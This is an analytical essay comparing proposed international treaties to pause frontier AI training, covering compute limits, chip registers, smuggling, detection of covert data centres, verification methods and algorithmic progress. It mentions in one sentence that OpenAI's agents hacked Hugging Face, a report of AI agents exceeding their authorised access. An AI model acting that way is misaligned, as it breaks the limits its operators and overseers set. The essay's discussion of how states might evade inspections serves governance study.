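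Somebody must also have the authority to lower the limit. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. That may be too slow, since some researchers want a review every couple of months. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Their vetoes are meant to stop anyone weakening the treaty. But a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve, so either country could undermine the treaty by refusing to lower the limit. The version on the book's website avoids this with a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority, although the two leading AI powers may be less willing to let other countries outvote them.

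### What would happen to existing models

Developers had exceeded PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP before PauseAI was founded. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to exceed it, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. Between 50 and 100 had passed MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. A treaty would have to withdraw these models, freeze them at their present level, or leave them alone.

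Miotti's treaty would require governments to prohibit the "possession and use" of any system above 10^24 FLOP, including existing ones, which would cover essentially every leading chatbot. In 2023 that would have affected only a few products, but now it would take away tools that a great many people use at work. The ban would also be impossible to enforce fully. Some developers have published their models' parameters, so anyone may have a copy, and MIRI thinks governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models.

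Under MIRI's proposal, people could keep using existing models and developers could make small changes to them, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train one further. That limit is 1% of the compute used to train a model at PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

PauseAI's proposal doesn't mention models already in use. Its main demand concerns training, so companies could presumably keep selling the models they have. But the proposed agency would also have to approve deployments, and it could approve only models without dangerous capabilities. If it applied that rule to services already running, it might shut some of them down. Read literally, the proposal would also forbid further training of today's leading models, even a small update to fix a safety problem, because the updated models would still be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI surely doesn't want that, so a final text would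 need an exception for such updates.

The audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would take place at intervals during a model's development. The recommendations include no procedure for withdrawing a model already in use.

Leaving existing models in use is easier to negotiate, but it is only as safe as the models are. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Each year without a treaty adds more capable models to those it would leave in use, and at some point MIRI's approach would no longer be safe by MIRI's own standards.

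### What a limit on initial training misses

A developer can improve an AI system without a large initial training run. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. If a treaty limited only initial training, a company could still use as much compute as it liked for reinforcement learning on an existing model.

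MIRI deals with this most directly. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty is subject to the stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. But under MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks, and the draft lets people keep clusters of that size outside monitored facilities. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, so an owner who trained without it would be breaking the law, but might well go undetected. The treaty would also need to add up the compute used in successive runs on the same model. Otherwise a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each under the limit.

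PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP covers compute "used for training", without separating the initial run from later ones. Miotti's limit applies to the compute required to develop a system, which probably also includes later training. Scholefield and her co-authors let the safety institutes decide what to count, because researchers disagree about whether to include only the initial run or also later training and use.

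Distillation is harder to catch. A developer has a large "teacher" model generate text, then trains a smaller "student" model on it. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount MIRI would prohibit and a two-hundredth of PauseAI's compute limit. Generating those tokens with a 100-billion-parameter teacher takes roughly another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but that is running an existing model, not training one.

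A compute limit alone would allow this student model. PauseAI's capability test would prohibit it if the developer could expect it to surpass GPT-4. MIRI's draft would require approval for the training run because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP. The developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list, so the technical body could block distillation by leaving it off the list. Miotti's treaty would regulate the student but ban the largest teacher models. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't specifically address distillation, though the institutes could add other measures to their compute threshold.

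Finally, a developer can give a model more computation when people use it. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A training limit doesn't apply to this, however much compute it uses. MIRI recognises the problem and describes OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. Its technical body would watch for new ways to make existing models more capable, and could respond by lowering the training limits. But lower limits on new training wouldn't restrict an existing model that turned out to be more capable than anyone thought.

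*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a treaty based on MIRI's that would also let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. The paper argues that once dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to monitor use too. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. MIRI expects that either method would be much harder than detecting training and might become impossible.

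Of the four texts, only Miotti's bans the use of models above its limit. PauseAI's agency would test a model before deployment, which helps only if the tests reveal what the model can do when given a lot of computation to reason with. The institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could count the computation used to run a model towards their threshold. But a developer doesn't know during training how much computation its customers will later use, so it is hard to see how that could be a condition for starting a training run.

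A treaty that closes more of these gaps has to regulate more everyday activity. A ban on initial training runs above 10^25 FLOP would affect a handful of companies. MIRI's rules on further training would apply to any business that adapts an existing model at a large enough scale, and rules on use would apply to customers too. The stricter drafts would probably prevent more of the dangerous development, but polls about a "pause" don't measure how many people would accept them.

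### What would end the halt

Most arms treaties set no conditions for ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a range of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None specifies when the whole treaty would end, and most only regulate how a single country can leave. Negotiators had little need for such a clause, because hardly anyone hopes to use biological weapons safely one day. Many supporters of a pause want advanced AI eventually, so their treaty would need an end condition, which diplomats have little experience writing.

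PauseAI demands a guarantee of safety, which is the highest standard of the four. No other industry meets that standard if it is taken literally. Scholefield and her co-authors mention that American nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. If governments accepted the same annual risk for an AI system that could kill everyone, the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year, so there is a case for demanding more of AI developers. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, and nobody has comparable data for a superintelligence. Negotiators would probably have to replace "guaranteed" with a numerical limit on risk and find a way to measure that risk.

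PauseAI also requires strong democratic control, so that no single company or country controls a superintelligence. A technical proof of safety would not satisfy this condition. PauseAI doesn't define democratic control further, but a treaty with China would have to define it in terms that a one-party state could accept.

Miotti's treaty has a lower standard. The agency could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But the agency would also do the research on how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own work. Its scientists might be too eager to declare success, or reluctant to lift the ban because their institution exists because of it.

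MIRI's agreement would last indefinitely. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. It suggests conditions for relaxing the agreement, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and each one would give a government that liked the halt another reason to prolong it.

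The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would hold back each model above the threshold until the institutes are convinced that its risk is acceptable, so there would be no general halt to end. The institutes may ask the developer for a safety case. This is the easiest condition to meet, because the institutes can approve a modest improvement without deciding whether superintelligence is safe. For the same reason, it gives the least protection against a gradual approach to a dangerous level, where each step looks much like the last.

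### Who would judge

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires scientific consensus and public buy-in, and somebody would have to establish whether they exist. Finke considers having a council of experts settle the scientific part. Governments could ask it, for instance, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years if unrestricted development resumed. He expects governments to resist this, because the council might worry about different risks or be more or less cautious than they are. They could instead give the council a list of specific problems to check off, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Researchers would find it easier to agree on whether the listed problems had been solved, but solving them would prove safety only if the list was complete.

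Public consent is even harder to establish. Support for a halt depends so much on the alternative offered that a government could get the poll result it wanted by choosing the question. A referendum or a vote in parliament would establish consent within one country, but an AI system built there could endanger all the others, and none of the four drafts includes a way to ask those countries' citizens.

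The treaty would also prohibit the systems on which researchers could best test alignment methods. They could show that a method works on permitted models, but they could only predict whether it would work on a superintelligence until somebody built one. Waiting would not remove this problem, although better theory might reduce it. Finke suggests raising the compute limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once, so that researchers could test their methods on slightly stronger models at each step and governments could stop if the results were bad. MIRI mentions a cautious, globally monitored AI project as another possible condition. Both approaches involve some risk before the proof is complete, so anyone who insists on a guarantee first would have to reject them.

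Judges will probably disagree, so the treaty's default matters. A fixed-term pause ends unless governments agree to extend it, while a pause under an indefinite treaty like MIRI's continues unless they agree to end it, and either the United States or China could keep it in place alone. Finke points out that a fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedents, but that developers who expected it to expire would prepare for a burst of activity, and companies would know when to lobby. He recommends a compromise in which governments agree on a fixed period and set up an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for resuming development. The compromise would also let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

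This compromise gives the experts time, but governments would have to sign before they know the terms. The United States might hesitate to stop its companies for five years if an organisation in which China had a vote would then decide when they could resume. A right to withdraw would reassure it, but if either of the two leading countries used that right, the pause would effectively end. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them.

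### Whether a pause could last that long

A pause might collapse before anyone could meet its exit condition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that agree to pause, and examines when keeping the agreement is no longer in their interest. Chips continue to improve and accumulate during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed training would reach the old frontier, and the less time its rival would have to notice and respond. Cooperation holds as long as each country gains at least as much from the agreement as it gives up for the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

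In Gan's example, that point comes after 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries conduct and verify extends the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the numbers he chose and are not a forecast. But even the longest period is under three years, while MIRI is preparing for a halt of decades.

MIRI's draft addresses the cause of the problem. The United States and China could limit the number of AI chips that factories produce each year to enough for replacing old chips and modestly expanding approved uses. If the world's computing power grew very slowly, the time available to respond to a secret project would also shrink slowly, making a long pause easier to sustain. This limit would extend the treaty from training runs to the whole chip industry, including the production of chips used only to run existing models.

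## How compliance would be checked

Inspectors would have three jobs under a pause treaty: finding the AI chips, searching for undeclared sites, and checking what the declared chips compute. Governments could start finding the chips now, because few companies make advanced ones. They can find most data centres with 10,000 chips or more unless someone works to hide them, but a site with a hundred chips looks like any other building. Checking what the chips compute depends on equipment that engineers have mostly not built yet. Until they do, inspectors would have to be in the data centres, and operators might have to switch off chips that nobody can check.

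*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, taps on the network links between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its conclusions don't extend to small covert runs.

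### Finding and registering the chips

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it was installed in a declared site. They would need to watch only a few places. MIRI says that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. That memory also helps inspectors tell an AI chip from a phone chip. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

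China is building its own chip supply chain, which would weaken this bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two obstacles: American export controls make it expensive for China to manufacture chips at scale, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese chips also need more power than Nvidia's, according to experts cited in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, so a hidden cluster of them would be somewhat easier to find. But TSMC's records would not cover chips that China made itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories from the first day. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, because a plant that makes frontier chips is too large and complex to hide, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

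Monitoring factories would not track the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all the computing power ever sold dates from the past 12 months, so recent invoices would cover most of it. MIRI would still search for the rest, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Nvidia's invoices alone would not be enough, because Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s.

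Inspectors would compare the sales invoices of chip designers and server makers with what each buyer declares. A company that bought 50,000 chips but has electricity for only 20,000 would have to explain the difference. Foreign inspectors could check a sample rather than every invoice, which would expose fewer commercial secrets.

Customs records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price MIRI gives. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, so Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

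Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, including its location and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because a timetable in an appendix to the same draft allows two years for registering the smallest clusters. Under that timetable, governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

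Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to larger monitored sites, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would visit each site and compare the chips with the register. This is intrusive for small owners, but it reduces thousands of possible locations to a number inspectors can manage.

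### Chips that are already missing

Chip smuggling shows how badly tracking works today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

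Other estimates use different evidence. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, which converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. That is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain part of the difference, but SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's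 chips.

Smugglers also got past inspections. Nvidia requires buyers of its best servers to certify how they use them and to accept visits. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* says local salespeople at Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often carried out these checks, although they had an interest in selling more. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case showed American inspectors dummy servers, and have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says US officials have also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks.

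Treaty inspectors would have better incentives than Nvidia's, because many would work for a rival government that wanted to find violations. But they might face a whole state trying to deceive them, whereas Nvidia's inspectors faced a few companies. Instead of just counting boxes, treaty inspectors would have to check that each server contained working chips with the serial numbers on the register.

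Many of the smuggled chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres rather than at hidden sites. Under MIRI's treaty, China could keep them if it declared them. Its government would then have to admit that Chinese companies had obtained them in breach of American law, so the treaty would probably need an amnesty.

A register has to record who uses the chips as well as where they are. Before the United States tightened its rules, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that American officials suspect of smuggling, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

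*How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the 4.5 million, according to the paper, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure overlaps with the smuggling estimates, so adding them together would count some chips twice. It is a rough upper limit on how many chips a state could have gathered in secret, and nobody has shown that any state has done so.

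### Searching for undeclared sites

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and an analyst can see the cooling equipment from above. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and needs cooling towers or very large chillers. Very few American commercial buildings close to that size have a cooling tower, so a tower on one would stand out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container.

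In a test the paper cites, a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The claim that detection gets unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Thermal images also help, since large sites are hotter than their surroundings. Aircraft give a closer view than satellites, but a state can keep them out of its airspace, while satellites need no permission.

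Electricity records are another source of evidence, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, unlike an office building. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, so MIRI suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data centre.

Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Monitoring that many seems manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Monitoring the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would be harder, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. Electricity records also come from utility companies, so inspectors would depend on the state they were checking, and the records would not include a site with its own generators.

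Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can expose a covert project even in a small building, although fewer people know about a smaller project. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government would pick its most loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower. To encourage reporting, MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and voids any contract that forbids such reports.

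Interviews with builders, cooling technicians and hardware sellers could reveal inconsistencies, but Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how well people can lie. Improved lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and follow payments for chips and equipment. The agencies' findings are hard to use in public, because other countries have little reason to take an agency's word, and an agency that explains how it knows about a site may lose its source.

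MIRI's draft provides for a challenge inspection when someone has a credible lead. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime inspectors may watch it and search the people and vehicles that leave. These inspections have two serious limits. Each country faces at most 20 a year, so inspectors could follow up leads but could not search thousands of buildings. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must also agree to every inspection, so either country could veto one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would have only that suspicion to act on.

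### How many chips a covert run would need

The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, 16 H100-equivalents, would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, or two on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions about chip speed. To finish in six months (about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds), a cheat would need more chips:

- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) = 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- 6.3 × 10^16 ÷ (4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip) = about 160 chips, or 64 at MIRI's speed of 9.9 × 10^14

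At MIRI's price, these chips would cost between $2 million and $5 million. They would fit into one or two shipping containers, so satellites would not find them.

| Size of the hidden run | Chips needed to finish in six months | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 64 to 160 | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 640 to 1,600 | Probably not |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,400 to 16,000 | Perhaps, if nobody conceals it |
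| 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 to 160,000 | Very likely, though concealment could work at the lower end |

A run just above MIRI's limit would break the treaty without producing anything remarkable, since people could keep using existing models trained with more compute. To surpass today's best models, a country would probably need a run in the lower half of the table, and would struggle to hide the site.

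Compliance would become harder to check if training methods kept improving, because a hidden site would need fewer chips to train the same model. At the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, and a hidden site could then train it in six months with 240 to 590 chips.

Spreading a training run over many sites would also make each site harder to see, and would make satellite images and electricity records much less useful. Developers usually keep chips close together because the chips exchange a lot of data during training, but newer methods need less of this exchange. MIRI's draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so splitting up a cluster would not make it legal.

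A cheat who spreads chips across more sites also needs more staff and more leases, and still has to get the chips from somewhere. Production records are the best defence against this kind of cheating, because inspectors can track chips from the factory regardless of how the owner later arranges them. The records work much less well for chips that went missing before the treaty began.

### What the declared chips are doing

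At a declared site, inspectors would need to know that the operator's account of its work is true and that the chips did nothing else. They would begin with the operator's logs, which record what code ran on which chips and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cloud companies' usage data among the methods governments could use today. But the operator controls the software that writes the logs, so inspectors would need a way to check the logs' accuracy.

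Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the operator saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies at random, rerun the training between them with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the second copy. If the operator has falsified 1% of the records, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, however large the data centre is. Even honest reruns can differ slightly from the original, and researchers are still working on how to tell such differences from fraud.

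A perfect match shows that the declared work happened, but the chips could have done other work in the remaining time. One way to check is to measure how much electricity they used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and found that power readings alone are weak evidence. The energy per operation varies with how the operator runs a chip, so the same reading fits very different amounts of computation.

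When the inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the computation that the power readings could not rule out fell to about 6% of the machine's capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that is still equivalent to 6,000 chips, which could carry out 10^24 FLOP in about five days. Inspectors would want power meters anyway because they are cheap and reveal little about the work, but only in combination with other methods.

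Another approach is to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would calculate a hash of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later pick some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The gateway would also rewrite the parts of each message that could hide a signal, and even out the timing of messages.

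Such a gateway would not have to be perfect. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so smuggling it out would take more than six years at a kilobyte per second, or just over two days at a megabyte per second. But a useful research finding might fit into a few kilobytes. The design also assumes that guards stop anyone from carrying out a disk. Nobody has built the gateway, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months.

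Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the limit would let an operator serve customers but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors would not need to see any data, but they would have to control the network equipment, and legitimate work that needs fast connections would suffer. The method would stop working if developers learned to train over slow connections.

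Chips could eventually do some of the checking. A chip might count its own operations, sign a record of the software it ran, or stop working without a valid licence. Baker and colleagues say this would give inspectors the clearest view but poses severe security problems. The inspected state could tamper with the chips in its possession, and the other state might not trust whoever made them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists operation counters, remote off-switches and proof-of-training protocols among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

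If none of this gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off while inspectors make sure they stay off. Verifying that a chip is off is far easier than verifying what it is computing, so a treaty could be enforced at declared sites even with immature verification technology, but people would lose AI services that they could have used safely.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

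Data centres contain things that no government wants a rival to see, such as military work, customers' data and the parameters of unreleased models. A leak of those parameters could also defeat the treaty's purpose, since anyone who copied a dangerous model could run it without having to train one.

Arms control offers only a partial model for checking compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh departing lorries, and in some cases X-ray them, without entering the plants. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals so that its staff need not watch everything in person. Weighing lorries works because missiles are heavy, but a data centre training a new model can look the same from the outside as one serving a chatbot, so inspectors need some information about the computation itself.

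Baker and colleagues want small computer clusters that both sides physically secure. The operator would send in its code, data and models, the cluster would rerun the work, and inspectors would learn only whether the work matched the declaration and met the rules. But each side may suspect that the other has tampered with the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this by using no processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive optical splitter at the exit would divide the light in the cable, so that the inspected side could see exactly what the inspectors received. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the gateway needed, and neither could control the result.

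MIRI's draft relies more on procedure. Inspectors would read code and data under supervision and could not remove storage devices. For challenge inspections, both the accused state and the requesting state would have to approve the team. Sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. MIRI admits that other countries might consider this unfair. This arrangement is also risky, because a state that wanted to cheat would probably put its project in a military facility.

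The register itself is sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of every large data centre to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. MIRI's draft would require more of other countries, because its technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. France or India would therefore have to disclose information to both powers without either having to do the same in return.

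### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it misses | What it reveals about those inspected | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory monitoring | Chips sold before the treaty | Production figures, some trade secrets | Could begin now |
| Sales and customs records | Smuggled and resold chips | Who buys what | In use |
| Register and site counts | Anything undeclared | Location and size of data centres | Could begin now |
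| Satellites and aircraft | Small or concealed sites | Little | In use |
| Electricity records | Small sites, private generators | Little | Usable now, if utilities cooperate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Small, loyal teams | Possibly any secret | Available; effectiveness unknown |
| Operators' logs | False entries | Customers and projects | Usable now |
| Rerunning declared work | Undeclared work | Models, code and data, unless a secure cluster hides them | Needs research |
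| Power meters on site | Much hidden work, if used alone | Little | Meters exist; the analysis needs work |
| Fingerprinting gateway | Work whose results stay inside or leave by hand | Fingerprints and sampled data | Design only |
| Limits on links | Training methods that tolerate slow links | Little | Needs engineering |
| Features in chips | Tampering by a capable state | Depends on the design | Needs years of development |

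The methods that are ready mostly show where chips are, and checking what the chips are doing would require methods that are still unfinished. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand attempts by a capable state to defeat them. Installing them would take another one to two years if engineers could retrofit existing chips, or perhaps four if they had to wait for new ones.

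Baker and colleagues found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the three technical approaches until substantial progress is made. They see reason for optimism because a state that cheats would have to evade all six approaches. If each approach independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch 98% of violations, and the three that rely on people would catch 88%.

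Those numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A security service that can frighten potential whistleblowers can also coach staff for interviews and look for foreign spies. If all three methods succeeded or failed together, they would catch only 50%. The technical approaches would add most in countries where people are afraid to talk, so it matters that engineers test them before a treaty enters into force. If governments began that work only after signing, they would spend the first years choosing between switching off chips and trusting a rival they could not fully check.

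## Why research would have to be restricted too

A fixed compute threshold would protect people less each year, even if inspectors could account for every chip, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need about 10^24 in two years. If they improve tenfold a year, that drop will take one year. MIRI would therefore prohibit research into better training methods, and PauseAI would consider limits on publishing them. Such rules are harder to define and enforce than a limit on training runs, since a few people with a few chips may be able to develop a useful idea.

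### How fast a threshold weakens

The threefold rate that MIRI uses comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The highest estimate is 16-fold to 60-fold, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and the lowest is Gundlach's 1.6-fold, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

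Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining. MIRI included later training and measured how quickly developers catch up, by fitting a line through models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. Catching up is probably easier than leading, because others have already shown what works. Gundlach held the size of the model and its training data fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues, from experience rather than detailed evidence, that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. If so, a treaty that restricted training methods but ignored data would leave much of that progress unrestricted.

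The table shows how the different rates would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unregistered, could train a model with that capability in one year.

| Improvement per year | Time until the capability takes 10^24 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
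| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 11 months |

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Governments would have time to lower the threshold if the decline were steady, but they might not after a jump. MIRI also worries that a completely different approach to AI could need so little compute that no threshold would help.

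### If large experiments stopped

A ban on large training runs would itself slow the search for better methods, since researchers test their ideas by training models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tried to estimate how much. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. About half could have been developed with no more than 8 H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 could repeat in just over a day.

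These figures leave out failed experiments and many of the larger runs that confirm whether a method works at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that, according to practitioners, many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. A small secret laboratory might therefore invent something as important as the transformer but be unable to tell it from its other promising ideas. Experiments are also getting larger. Barnett expects that, if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A limit on hardware would then slow research more than it would have in the past.

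Another reason to expect a slowdown is that much of the past progress in methods depended on training runs growing. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other innovations from the literature. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. This switch accounts for 72% of the gains (measured on a logarithmic scale) in the 2025 version of the paper. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing, this source of progress would probably end.

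Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year may then be the best guide to how fast methods would still improve. Even that would be too fast for a pause lasting decades. After 20 years at that rate, a single H100 could take about two and a half days to reach a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that long, but MIRI points out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much better methods are possible.

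A short pause could work without restrictions on research. If research reduces the compute needed threefold each year, six months of progress reduces it by a factor of only 1.7, although a 60-fold annual reduction would mean a factor of almost 8. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

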